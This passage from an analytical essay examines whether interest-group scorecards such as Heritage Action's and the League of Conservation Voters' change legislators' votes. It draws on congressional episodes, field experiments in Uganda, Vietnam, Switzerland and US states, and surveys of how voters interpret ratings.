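Leaders could also keep a vote off the scorecard by passing a bill by voice vote, in which members call out together and nobody records their names. House leaders did this in September 2011 with a short-term transportation bill, after Heritage Action announced that it would score the bill. Roll Call's *GOP Blows Past Heritage Key Vote* (2011) noted that when a powerful group key-votes a bill, at least one member traditionally objects and forces a roll call. Nobody did, not even the members of the Republican Study Committee, a conservative caucus with close ties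 to Heritage Action. Roll Call's *What Happens When a Key Vote Isn't So Key* (2011) treated the episode as a sign of Heritage Action's mixed record with leaders.

Members may have chosen the voice vote because they cared about their grades and wanted to avoid a roll call, or they may simply have wanted to finish quickly. Because the first explanation is possible, any study of roll calls may miss the bills on which members most fear a bad grade.

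Roll Call's *VAWA Vote Deals Another Blow to Heritage Action* (2013) counted the Republicans who voted against Heritage Action's recommendations on several key votes in early 2013. The shares in the table are approximate because they are based on the number of Republicans in each chamber at the time, including any who were absent.

| Vote | Republicans who defied Heritage Action | Share of Republicans in the chamber |
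|---|---|---|
| Deal to avoid the "fiscal cliff", Senate | about 40 | 85% |
| The same deal, House | 85 | 35% |
| Changes to Senate filibuster rules | 29 | 64% |
| Aid after Hurricane Sandy, Senate | 7 | 16% |
| The same aid, House | 49 | 21% |
| Violence Against Women Act, Senate | 23 | 51% |

Heritage Action lost all of these votes, but most House Republicans sided with it on the fiscal cliff and Sandy aid, and those bills passed because Democrats supported them. Heritage Action could have changed dozens of Republican votes and still lost, or it could have changed none, since many Republicans already disliked tax increases and unfunded spending.

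The fiscal-cliff deal, which prevented most of the scheduled tax increases, is the most informative of these votes. Heritage Action opposed the deal in both chambers, but Republican senators were more than twice as likely as House Republicans to vote for it. Most senators were years away from a primary, and their own leader, Mitch McConnell, had negotiated the deal. Any effect of the advance notice was much too weak to keep senators from supporting the deal under those conditions.

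Even in the previous Congress, when Heritage Action was supposedly at its most powerful, Republicans had sided with it on only 73 percent of its key votes in the Senate and 66 percent in the House.

### Calls, primaries and activists

NOTUS reported that defying Heritage Action in those years could bring a flood of phone calls or, occasionally, a primary challenger. In 2014 Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, lost his primary to Dave Brat, an economics professor. Brat cited Cantor's lifetime Heritage Action score of 52 percent as one reason for running.

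Brat also attacked Cantor over immigration, and an ambitious challenger would probably have found reasons to run without a scorecard. But other Republicans had seen a low score help a challenger make his case against one of the most powerful members of the House. If that frightened some of them into voting with Heritage Action more often, their scores would have risen and they might never have faced a challenger. A study limited to primaries where a score came up would miss these members.

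The threat was stronger in some places than others. During the 2013 government shutdown, Heritage Action infuriated House Republican leaders by marking members down for votes to fund the Affordable Care Act, according to National Review. Its chief executive, Michael Needham, later said that even some good conservatives didn't score 100 percent and that he expected members to be able to explain their records at home. A Republican from Massachusetts, unlike one from a safe seat in Alabama, could read this as permission to score lower.

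The phone calls may have mattered more than the grades. *Tea Party Influence*, by Bailey, Mummolo and Noel, studies the conservative protest movement that was at its height when Heritage Action began. It separates the effects of local activists, public opinion, group endorsements and politicians' own identification with the movement. Activists affected how members voted on the issues the movement cared about. Constituents' opinions had virtually no effect, and group endorsements mostly had no effect on votes in Congress.

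This evidence is about endorsements rather than grades, so it tests the scorecard only indirectly. It suggests that a group without local activists would get much less out of publishing scores. Heritage Action's scorecard may have been most useful for telling activists which offices to call.

### After Trump

Heritage Action's scores mattered less once Republicans began to judge loyalty by a member's standing with Trump. A former senior Heritage official told NOTUS that a member could have a bad score and it "doesn't really matter" if Trump liked them. Representative Mike Kelly of Pennsylvania, a close Trump ally, had a score of 49 percent, one of the lowest among House Republicans, and said he wasn't worried. Jim Jordan, who had credited the group with moving the party to the right, said he and the group no longer worked together as closely. Ryan Walker, Heritage Action's executive vice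 president, denied that its influence had declined.

Kelly's scores also show how much a grade can move for other reasons. He had received 96 percent in the previous Congress, when Democrats controlled the House and Republicans could oppose most of what came to the floor. His score fell by almost half once Republicans were in the majority and had to help pass spending bills. We would expect that drop from Harbridge-Young and Snead's finding, and it may have had little to do with Trump.

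Several Republicans told reporters that scores didn't affect their votes. Kelly said of the scorecard, "I don't follow any of it actually." Josh Hawley of Missouri, the only senator with a perfect score at the time, said he knew he had never changed his vote "based on a score" and added that he was proud of his rating.

These denials are weak evidence, because a member whose vote had changed would have good reasons to deny it. Voters expect their representatives to use their own judgment, and if a member admitted deferring to one group, others might demand the same. One conservative strategist told NOTUS that no lawmaker would admit to a reporter that they were listening to an outside group. Hawley may well be right about himself, since a senator who agrees with Heritage Action on everything would score 100 percent without trying. But a member can also sincerely deny being influenced and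 be wrong, because someone who rules out a position early to avoid the group's objection never notices himself changing his vote.

The behavior of congressional offices is better evidence than members' statements. According to a Heritage Action spokesperson, congressional staff still call to ask which votes the group plans to score, and some complain when their boss has missed a vote that would have raised his score. The spokesperson had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's true, some offices care enough to plan around scored votes, although showing up for a vote is much easier than switching sides on it.

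Privately, members once cared a great deal about their scores. NOTUS reported that some said in meetings they would rough up Needham if they ever ran into him, because their scores were lower than they wanted. Their anger shows that a low score could hurt, but it also suggests that the threat of one had failed in those cases, since they had already voted against the group.

Heritage Action now describes its scorecard in milder terms. Garrett Bess, one of its vice presidents, told The Washington Times that it was "a tool of education" and that members always knew the group's position before a vote. In the same article, Matt Schlapp, the chairman of the American Conservative Union, explained Elise Stefanik's rise in the party leadership by saying that a score had to be read alongside the member's district. Stefanik represented a marginal district, while Liz Cheney, whom she replaced, represented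 overwhelmingly conservative Wyoming.

Heritage Action has also changed which votes it scores. In the Congress that began in 2025, it had announced only twelve key votes by the end of March 2026, far fewer than in the first eight months of 2011. They included the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget law. *Heritage Action Scorecard Reveals Which Lawmakers Are Fighting for Conservative Values* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that members could also improve their scores by voting to turn Trump's executive orders into law. The Club for Growth also seems to grade leaders more favorably than it once did. *Club for Growth Releases Congressional Scorecard* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson received a perfect score for 2025 and called the group "a strong partner".

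When the interest group, the Speaker and the president all want the same vote, the roll call doesn't show which of them a member followed. Researchers could learn more from the years when Heritage Action opposed Speaker John Boehner, because members had to choose between them.

The scorecard still separates Republicans from one another. McKinnon reported that only 6 percent of House members had a perfect score, which is about 26 people, or roughly one in eight House Republicans. Susan Collins, who had the highest LCV score of any Republican senator, got 23 percent. Some of the key votes divide the party. Heritage Action's *Key Votes* includes a January 2026 amendment to remove earmarks (funds for specific local projects) from a spending bill, and the July 2025 bill against a central bank digital currency. Digital currency matters to crypto advocates, who have also adopted the practice of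 announcing scored votes in advance.

### When the groups take opposite sides

The Chamber and Heritage Action disagree most openly about federal spending that helps business. A Republican can't please both on such votes, so knowing that the groups are scoring them is no longer a reason to vote one way or the other. The scorecards can still change individual votes without changing the total. If the Chamber's letter persuades five members to vote yes and Heritage Action's notice persuades five others to vote no, the total is the same as if neither group had announced that it would score the vote.

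One such fight concerned the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers pay for American exports. The Chamber wanted Congress to renew the bank's authority, while Heritage Action and the Club for Growth regarded the bank as a subsidy for large companies. In 2015 the Club for Growth sent an alert urging members of Congress not even to cosponsor a renewal bill. The bank's authority lapsed that summer, and its supporters forced a vote with a petition signed by a majority of the House.

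The groups took the same sides in 2021 on the bipartisan infrastructure bill, which included about $550 billion in new spending on roads, broadband and other projects.

| Vote | Republicans voting yes, as the Chamber wanted | Republicans voting no, as Heritage Action wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank, House, October 2015 | 127 | 117 |
| Infrastructure bill, Senate, August 2021 | 19 | 30 |
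| Infrastructure bill, House, November 2021 | 13 | 200 |

House Republicans split almost evenly on the bank but voted overwhelmingly against the infrastructure bill. The groups took the same positions both times, so those positions can't explain the difference. The bills were very different, and the infrastructure bill was a priority of a Democratic president. Trump had attacked it too.

Party leaders probably explain much of the gap between the chambers in 2021. McConnell and 18 other Republican senators voted for the bill. House Republican leaders urged their members to vote no, and only 13 defied them. The Chamber's support evidently didn't outweigh that pressure for most House Republicans, though it may have made the vote easier for a few of the 13. In the Senate, well over a third of the Republicans who voted supported the bill despite Heritage Action's opposition.

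A better comparison would follow individual Republicans through both kinds of fight. If primaries give Heritage Action its power, members in safe seats should side with it more often as their primaries approach, while members who have just won one should feel freer to side with the Chamber. Primary dates are set long before most bills reach the floor, so neither group can choose them, although party leaders can still choose when to hold a vote.

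Votes are also harder to interpret when a technology measure is part of a large bill. In *Defining the Future of Business*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce takes credit for winning House passage of a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. But the House voted on the ban only as part of the budget bill, which also covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration and passed by one vote. A yes vote on that bill doesn't show what a member thought about AI, let alone whether the Chamber had persuaded them. The Senate voted on the ban separately and removed it, 99 to 1. The ACLU scored that vote, but because all but one senator voted the same way, it barely distinguishes senators' records on AI.

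## Experiments that put legislators under scrutiny

Observational studies such as Roberts and Bell's can't fully separate the effect of announcing a scored vote from an interest group's reasons for announcing it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators face extra scrutiny.

Researchers have run such experiments on members of parliament and local councilors in Uganda, delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, and American state legislators. None tested a scorecard from a group with its own policy positions. Some used scorecards but measured how hard politicians worked, not how they voted. Those that did measure votes tested the effect of letters, calls and polls.

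### Two scorecards in Uganda

Between 2007 and 2011, the Africa Leadership Institute, a nonprofit in Kampala, graded every elected member of Uganda's parliament. Humphreys and Weinstein helped design the scorecard and built an experiment around it, which they report in *Policing Politicians* (2012). The institute gave letter grades for work in full sessions, in committee and in the constituency. It counted how often members attended and how many lines they spoke, and it sent teams to check whether they kept a local office. Members had plenty of room to improve, since the average member attended 23 of 87 sitting days and 40 members never spoke on the floor. The scorecard also described members' political positions, but the institute didn't grade those.

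In December 2007 the institute wrote to tell all members that a lottery had picked 147 of them for workshops, where it would present their grades to their constituents. The researchers had first sorted members by party and by their scores so far, so the 147 and the rest started out alike. A typical workshop drew about 120 people, and the institute handed out 1,500 copies of a scorecard that used pictures instead of numbers. If members dreaded defending a bad grade at home, the 147 should have worked harder than the others.

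They didn't. The table gives members' percentile scores in 2010. The ranges are 95 percent margins of error, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Measure | Average without a workshop | Effect of being picked | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sessions | 53.6 | −4.7 | −11 to +2 |
| Committees | 52.8 | −2.3 | −10 to +5 |
| Constituency work | 49.1 | +1.1 | −6 to +8 |
| Rating by fellow members | 51.1 | −0.7 | −8 to +6 |

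The results rule out all but a tiny improvement in full sessions, though a moderate improvement in constituency work is still possible. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, cite a smaller and more encouraging pilot from 2007, in which the Ugandan members exposed to a scorecard were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions.

The lottery could test only the workshops, because the institute graded everyone. Attendance rose across the whole parliament after the first scorecard came out, and the BBC partly credited the scorecard. But Humphreys and Weinstein found that the increases around its early publicity were small and soon faded, and attendance fell after the launch of the second edition. Attendance followed almost the same path for members with and without workshops. Grading may have had some effect on all of them, but the experiment had no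 ungraded members to compare them with.

Humphreys and Weinstein also looked for harm from scorecards. A Ghanaian minister had complained on BBC radio that members would neglect their constituents to "sit in parliament and then please the scoreboard". Their theoretical model shows when that would happen. Suppose a member's constituents usually benefit when she attends parliament, but this week they would gain more if she visited a ministry to get their water supply repaired. Constituents hear only whether she attended, and this report is wrong with probability ε. If they re-elect her only when they hear that she attended, attending raises her chance of re-election from ε to 1 − ε, a gain of 1 − 2ε.

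If the reports are right 90 percent of the time, that gain is 80 percentage points, and she will go to the ministry only if helping her constituents matters more to her than that. If the reports are right 60 percent of the time, she gives up only 20 points by going. More accurate monitoring can therefore make even a conscientious member less useful, provided voters reward what the scorecard counts. Roll calls are an extreme case, because the record of who voted which way is almost never wrong.

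The data only weakly support this worry. In constituencies chosen for workshops, about 52 percent of households had piped or borehole water, compared with 60 percent elsewhere, and residents rated public services slightly lower. But the researchers tested seven such measures, and if the measures were independent, at least one would be statistically significant by chance about 30 percent of the time. For the minister's explanation to hold, members must also have shifted effort into graded work, but those facing workshops did no more of it than the others.

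Some members fought the scorecard by telling local officials not to cooperate with the institute or by sending the police to stop a workshop. Constituents guessed their member's performance in parliament less accurately where workshops took place than elsewhere. Humphreys and Weinstein suspect that members or their representatives, who came to about three-quarters of the workshops, explained away their grades.

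A later experiment on Ugandan district councils had better results, but only in some seats. Grossman and Michelitch worked with ACODE, a Ugandan nonprofit that scored 408 councilors in 20 districts on a 100-point scale. Councilors could earn up to 45 points for visiting schools, clinics, roads and other services to check on them, and up to 25 for work in the council itself. ACODE gave every councilor's score to district officials and party representatives. For a randomly chosen half of the councilors, it also held almost 700 community meetings in 2013 and 2014 and sent the scores out by text message.

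Across all councilors, the meetings improved an overall index of performance by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In competitive constituencies the improvement was 0.17 standard deviations, which would be roughly 3 points on ACODE's 100-point scale. This modest improvement also appeared in work that earned no points, which councilors who only wanted a better score would have had no reason to do. The researchers offered small grants to primary schools and counted the valid applications that councilors helped schools submit. In competitive seats, councilors facing meetings averaged 2.1 applications and the others averaged 1.4, although this difference was less certain statistically.

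The first scores to show improvement covered the year ending in June 2013, before the first meetings that fall. If the improvement was real, councilors were reacting to the prospect of exposure, since their constituents hadn't yet seen anything, which makes the result relevant to groups that send advance notices. The effect disappeared in 2014–15, when ACODE decided against holding meetings so close to an election.

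Grossman and Michelitch assigned the meetings at random, but couldn't do the same for how competitive each seat was. Councilors in competitive seats had lower scores to begin with and were less likely to belong to the ruling party. The researchers adjusted for both, but other differences may remain. They also defined competitive seats broadly, as those with a margin of victory below the median of 22 percentage points. A seat won by 20 points therefore counted as competitive, though few American strategists would call it that.

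Councilors also accepted ACODE as a judge, and 94 percent of them wanted it to extend the scorecard to the whole country. By contrast, the ruling party's members of parliament had held a formal inquiry into the national scorecard. Grossman and Michelitch suspect that local politicians resist scorecards less because less is at stake. If so, the positive result may not apply to a national legislature.

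### Vietnam: when party leaders are watching

Voters in a one-party state have little of the power that party leaders have to punish a delegate. Malesky and colleagues tested how delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly would respond to publicity under those conditions. They worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, which created web pages for 144 delegates randomly selected from about 460. During the mid-2010 session, each page showed the delegate's speeches and questions to ministers, with a scorecard that compared the delegate with the most active, average and least active delegates. The newspaper hand-delivered a letter telling each of the 144 that a large audience was following their page.

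The assembly doesn't publish delegates' votes on bills, so the researchers measured speeches, questions, and the share of questions that criticized the government. The pages had no clear effect on any of them. Compared with the previous session, delegates with pages asked 0.02 more questions each than the others. But the margin of error runs from about 0.27 fewer to 0.30 more, so the experiment could have missed a change almost as large as the 0.34 questions that delegates without pages asked on average.

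Malesky and colleagues then looked at where the pages had the most readers. In the provinces of the two major cities, which had the highest rates of internet subscription, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions than those without and cut their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12 percent compared with the control group. This suggests that delegates who felt watched kept quiet, as most delegates already did. But internet access was not randomly assigned to provinces, and delegates from big cities differ from rural ones in many ways. Malesky and colleagues call these findings more speculative. In *Sunshine Works*, a comment published by the World Bank, Anderson disputes their negative conclusion about transparency.

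In another of their comparisons, the 59 delegates with pages who agreed to an interview with the newspaper asked less critical questions than before. The extra publicity might have frightened them. But delegates who were planning to attack a minister may have turned the interview down, which would produce the same pattern even if publicity had no effect.

The clearest sign of harm was that delegates with pages were 10 percent less likely than the others to win another term in the 2011 election. This comparison does use the groups created by the lottery. Voters showed no sign of reacting to the pages, but the party was less likely to renominate these delegates, or it placed them in districts that were harder to win. The newspaper had told delegates that the pages were for their constituents, but party leaders seem to have been the ones who acted on them.

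### Publishing votes in Switzerland

Party leaders can benefit from publicity in a democracy too. Until 2013, members of the Swiss upper house, the Council of States, voted by raising their hands, and anyone who wanted to know how a member had voted had to search online video. In 2014 the chamber switched to electronic voting and began publishing each member's choices. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, used the change to study how publicity alone affects votes.

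The reform wasn't randomly assigned, but the lower house provides a comparison, because both chambers vote on the same bills and the lower house's voting rules didn't change. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that upper-house members broke with their party on 10 percent of votes before the reform and 6 percent after it, while the rate in the lower house fell from 5 to 4 percent. One point of the upper house's 4-point drop probably reflects something that affected both chambers, such as less divisive bills, so the estimated effect of publication would be the other 3 points. This estimate is right only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

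*Who Benefits from More Transparency in Parliamentary Voting?* (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2019) covers 298 final votes and around 68,000 individual decisions. The researchers watched videos to record how upper-house members had voted before the chamber began publishing votes. After it did, members broke with their party's majority less often, and members from the same canton, who represent the same voters, voted together less often. In a working paper, Benesch, Bütler and Hofer attribute the change to parties, which could now easily monitor their members and enforce discipline.

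Unlike the Ugandan and Vietnamese studies, this one measured votes on policy. It also shows that making an already available record easier to check can change votes, and a scorecard does roughly the same for roll calls. But the votes moved toward the party. That shift would look like success to a group such as the League of Conservation Voters, whose positions Democratic leaders nearly always share. Greater visibility could make it harder for a group to pull members away from their leaders, as Heritage Action tried to do under Boehner.

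Congress already publishes its roll calls, so an American scorecard adds much less to the public record than the Swiss reform did. The Swiss study also can't show how much a group's judgment of each vote adds to the effect of publishing it, because the parliament published every vote without comment.

### Letters and calls to American state legislators

The closest parallel to a key-vote alert is an experiment on fact-checking. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether the threat of exposure makes politicians more careful about what they claim. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent a series of letters to randomly chosen legislators in nine states. All nine states had an affiliate of the fact-checking organization PolitiFact (Nyhan 2013, *New at CJR*). The letters warned legislators that a bad rating could damage their reputation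 and lose them votes.

The warnings seem to have worked. The published version, *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), reports that legislators who received the letters were substantially less likely to get a negative rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. Like a key-vote alert, each letter warned of a possible penalty before the behavior it was meant to change. But the outcome depends on what fact-checkers and reporters noticed, and legislators who said less during the campaign would also have looked more accurate.

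Dropping a doubtful claim is also much easier than changing a vote. A legislator who stops repeating a false statistic loses little support, but a Montana senator who votes for background checks to please one group loses standing with another.

Two experiments by the political scientist Daniel Bergan did measure votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that recommends contacting legislators to influence policy, summarizes both. In New Hampshire, volunteers wrote to randomly chosen state legislators in favor of an upcoming bill. The legislators received about three messages each on average, and *Writing Your Representatives* reports that support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them. In the conclusion to his 2009 article, quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009), Bergan called the effect of such e-mail campaigns "substantial."

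In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned legislators to hear from their constituents about a specific bill. The contacts raised support by about 12 percentage points, according to an abstract published by Washington Monthly. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or the competitiveness of the district, unlike the pattern among Ugandan councilors. If fear of losing the next election had driven the response in Michigan, legislators in close districts should have responded more. Legislators may instead have learned something from the calls, or felt obliged to listen to constituents who took the trouble to call.

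These effects are surprisingly large. Michigan's legislature has 148 seats, so 12 points would amount to about 18 votes if constituents called every member. Phone calls probably couldn't change 18 members' minds on a bill that divides the parties as sharply as most of LCV's scored votes do. Many legislators may have had no firm position on the bill in the experiment.

Chance may also have inflated the estimates. If a researcher contacted half of a 148-member legislature and simply compared how the two halves voted, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way. Researchers can narrow it by accounting for party and past votes, but small experiments still tend to reach statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. It would therefore be unwise to plan a campaign on the assumption that three e-mails will shift votes by 20 points.

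An experiment in New Mexico suggests that legislators respond to information as well as pressure. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote with their constituents. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators would like to follow public opinion more closely but often don't know what it is.

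This effect could work against an interest group. If an accurate poll shows that most of a legislator's district disagrees with the group, the legislator will have more reason to ignore its grade. The experiment also measured agreement with opinion in each district, so legislators from different districts could respond to the same kind of information by voting in opposite ways. An interest group that sends a key-vote alert, by contrast, asks every member to vote the same way.

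*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists shared their expertise on pending policies with randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers found no evidence that it influenced the legislators' positions. The same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a legislative staff member. Legislators evidently found the information useful but were wary of getting it from lobbyists.

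These null results cast doubt on the idea that scorecards work by guiding busy offices. An interest group's key-vote alert, like the lobbyists' briefings, comes from a source with an obvious stake in the vote. But the lobbyists offered expertise and didn't threaten to grade anybody, so the results don't show that an alert would fail. They also don't contradict the finding by Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues that endorsements attract cosponsors, because members of Congress themselves passed on those endorsements, and legislators may trust a colleague more than a lobbyist.

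Overall, the state experiments suggest that messages from or about constituents influence legislators more than messages from lobbyists do. This is consistent with the evidence on Tea Party activists. So a group with a scorecard might win more votes by asking its members to call undecided legislators than by publishing a letter grade.

Recent evidence from Congress suggests smaller effects. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) is an observational study of roll calls on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. It finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts, and that lobbying has a modest effect on votes. Because it uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for contact with lobbyists, it can't rule out other explanations as well as an experiment could.

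### What carries over to interest group scorecards

The table sorts the studies by what they measured and what they found.

| Study | What legislators faced | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys and Weinstein, Uganda | Local workshops about their grades | Work in parliament and constituency | No improvement, with weak signs of harm |
| Grossman and Michelitch, Uganda | Local meetings about their scores | Performance of job duties | Improvement in competitive seats only |
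| Malesky and colleagues, Vietnam | Web pages with scorecards | Speeches and questions | No overall change, possible silencing, fewer re-elected |
| Nyhan and Reifler, nine US states | Letters warning of fact-checks | Accuracy of public claims | Fewer challenges to accuracy |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | E-mails from volunteers | Vote on a bill | 20 points more support |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Contacts from constituents | Vote on a bill | About 12 points more support |
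| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Poll results for their district | Votes on spending | More votes in line with the district |
| Camp and colleagues, two US states | Expertise from lobbyists | Policy positions | No effect |
| Benesch and colleagues, Switzerland | Online publication of votes | Votes with or against the party | More votes with the party |

Only one of the three scorecard experiments found any improvement, and only in some seats. All three graded effort, which is much easier to reward than a policy position because nearly everyone in a district wants their representative to turn up. A councilor who visits more schools pleases some voters without offending others. Nick Rahall could not have voted for the 2009 climate bill without angering his coal-mining district, however much he wanted a better LCV score. We should expect grades to influence votes like his less than they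 influence attendance.

Grossman and Michelitch expect even scorecards that measure effort to matter less where ideology dominates elections. Uganda's parties don't divide along a left–right line, which left room for voters to care about competence. In the United States, most voters who object to a Republican's score of zero from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) would not have voted Republican anyway.

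Interest groups also lack ACODE's neutrality. ACODE consulted politicians about its scorecard, checked its data carefully, and had no position on the bills before the councils. A legislator can dismiss a bad grade from the Chamber of Commerce or a teachers' union as the opinion of an opponent. This matters less if the audience is the group's own followers. Gun owners who trust the NRA don't need it to be neutral, and a Republican facing them in a primary has to worry about what they think. A partisan scorer could have more influence there than an impartial one, but none of these experiments tested this.

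The Ugandan result on competition is also hard to apply to members of Congress in safe seats. Grossman and Michelitch measured competition by the margin in the last general election and had no data on party primaries. Applying their finding without adjustment would put a safe-seat member who fears a primary challenger in the group that scorecards don't affect.

American voters can also learn about their legislators from many other sources. Before ACODE's meetings, only 9 percent of residents surveyed had heard at least something about its scorecard, and most said they couldn't judge their councilor's performance. In Congress, where party already predicts most scores, voters would learn something new from a grade mainly when a member votes differently from the party or when the subject is so new that the parties haven't settled their positions.

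Both Ugandan scorecards graded every legislator, so the experiments measured the effect of taking existing grades to constituents. They are more useful to a group deciding whether to spend money publicizing its scorecard than to one deciding whether to create one. The results suggest concentrating publicity on places where a challenger could plausibly win. Mailing the same leaflet to every district would probably waste most of the money, since the average effect in both experiments was close to zero.

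The finding that seems to carry over best is that legislators respond to the people who can punish them, whoever the publicity was meant for. Vietnamese leaders used their control of nominations, and Swiss parties apparently used the new records to enforce discipline. If an American group publishes scores for voters, party leaders and donors may read them first.

Publicity can also reassure the officials it was meant to deter. Phan (2025) argues in *Safety in Numbers* that where accountability is weak, transparency may increase corruption by changing officials' beliefs about the risks. Phan tested this on bureaucrats in Vietnam, so the evidence is only suggestive for legislators. Still, a senator who gets a zero from the League of Conservation Voters may be reassured to see how many colleagues did too.

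An interest group could separate the effect of threatening a grade from the effect of the information in its letter by randomly assigning undecided legislators to three sets. The first would get no letter, the second would get a letter stating the group's position, and the third would get the same letter with a sentence saying that the group would score the vote. The Bergan and Camp experiments do not separate these two effects.

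The main obstacle is sample size. To have a good chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two of the letters, the group would need about 270 votes by undecided legislators in each set, or roughly 800 in all. No single legislature has that many undecided members, so the group would have to repeat the experiment over many bills or in many states. Experiments of this general kind are possible in Congress. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had a political organization request meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of its members who were campaign donors. But they measured who got a meeting, which each office decides separately, so it would have mattered less if offices talked to each other.

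## Who reads the scores: voters, donors and staff

Vietnam's party leaders could act on the web pages about delegates because they controlled nominations. American voters can also punish a legislator for a bad score, but only if they see it, know what the group wants and care about the subject. Donors and congressional staff are far fewer, but they usually know the groups better.

### What voters learn from a rating

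Broockman and colleagues tested whether voters know enough about interest groups to use their ratings. In their first study, in 2017, they asked 3,178 Americans to place two groups on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The two were chosen at random from 45 of the groups that had raised the most campaign money. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know", and another 15 percent were the midpoint, which people often choose when they have no opinion. People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

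Many of those who did place a group assumed that it shared their views. Liberals were more likely to describe a conservative group as liberal or moderate than as conservative, and conservatives made the opposite mistake about liberal groups. Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection, and it is a problem for the common theory that voters can learn from groups they disagree with. Under that theory, someone who wants higher taxes on the rich should think less of a representative who gets a perfect score from Americans for Prosperity, an anti-tax group.

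The later studies, a 2018 survey of 3,958 people and a 2020 survey of 3,892, used real ratings of participants' own House members. Participants first said how they would vote on eight or nine bills. The researchers then told them their House member's name and party, and showed some participants in 2018 and all of them in 2020 a score that one group had given that member. Finally, participants guessed how the member had voted on the same bills. For example, someone who saw a rating from the League of Conservation Voters might have to guess the member's vote on a bill to let people spray pesticides near water without a permit.

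The ratings barely helped people guess how members had voted. In 2018, people who saw no rating guessed 68 percent of the votes correctly, and seeing a relevant rating made them 0.3 percentage points less accurate, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In 2020, a relevant rating made them 1.7 points more accurate, but almost all of that improvement came from one organization, the Human Rights Campaign, whose ratings concern gay and transgender rights. The ratings usually predicted members' votes well, and nearly everyone understood that a high score meant the group agreed with the member, but most people didn't know what the group wanted.

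In 2018, people who saw a high score instead of a low one thought their representative had voted their way on an average of 0.36 more of the eight or nine bills. A high score also increased support for the representative by about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly a seventh of the gap between how Democrats and Republicans rate the same party's members. This happened even when people disagreed with the group on the issue. Broockman and colleagues note that some people may simply have thought 100 out of 100 sounded good.

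This is bad for accountability, but it could make a scorecard more threatening to legislators. If voters treat any low score as a bad sign, a legislator could lose support over an F from a group that most of the district's voters would oppose if they knew its positions. In 2018, seeing a low rating rather than none reduced the number of votes on which people thought their representative agreed with them by 0.21. Seeing a high rating raised that number by 0.16. Low scores therefore seem to matter at least as much as high ones. However, legislators can advertise their good scores, and almost all of them have one from some group. A voter who sees a 100 from one group and a 0 from another may well ignore both.

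These results come from surveys in which people answered questions soon after reading a rating, while no opponent was campaigning against their representative. Broockman and colleagues say the effects might fade quickly or disappear in a competitive campaign. Outside a survey, voters might mostly see ratings from groups they already follow, or in advertisements that explain what the group stands for. The NRA may be an exception to voters' general ignorance of what groups stand for because it is so well known. Gun owners who read its grades in a members' magazine presumably know what an A means.

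### Why voters can still punish a vote

Other surveys suggest that voters care quite a lot about how their representatives vote. *Congressional Representation* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2021) used surveys from 2006 to 2018 that asked about 44 House votes. On a typical bill, about two in five respondents weren't sure how their representative had voted. Among the rest, roughly twice as many were right as wrong.

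With the representative, party and ideology held constant, people who agreed with their representative on every vote in the survey were 11 percentage points more likely to approve of him or her than people who agreed on only half. But people may assume that a representative they like agrees with them, which would make perceived agreement look more important than it is. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki therefore estimated the effect of only the part of perceived agreement that followed from representatives' actual votes. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in perceived agreement raised net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) by about 35 points. This estimate may apply mainly to people whose beliefs respond to what their representative does, so it could be too high for voters who pay no attention.

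They also ran two experiments. In 2009 they told some of 5,700 people how their representatives had voted on two of four bills, one of which was the climate bill that LCV had threatened members over. Approval rose by about 10 points when the vote matched the person's own view and fell by a similar amount when it didn't. People who already knew how their representative had voted barely reacted. In 2018 they told 2,000 people how their representatives had voted on four issues, but chose the reported votes at random, so some were true and some were false. They corrected the record afterward. The effect was about 9 points.

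These findings are compatible with those of Broockman and colleagues because the two teams gave people different information. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki told people how their representative had voted on a bill they had an opinion about. Broockman and colleagues gave them an interest group's rating of their representative, and most couldn't work out what it implied about the bill. As part of a separate project in the 2018 survey, Broockman and colleagues also told the participants who had seen no rating how their representatives had voted. This information had very large effects on support, so the participants evidently cared about the votes.

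The two teams roughly agree on how much voters know. Broockman and colleagues didn't let people answer "don't know", so some of the 68 percent of correct answers were lucky guesses. If 36 percent of people knew the answer and the rest guessed with even odds, 68 percent would be right. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki let people say they weren't sure and found that 43 percent were right.

A group that wants to influence voters should describe the votes it scores. A voter learns much more from "Voted to allow pesticide spraying near rivers without a permit" than from "12 percent". Labor unions described votes this way in their old voting tables, and a challenger can still do so in an advertisement.

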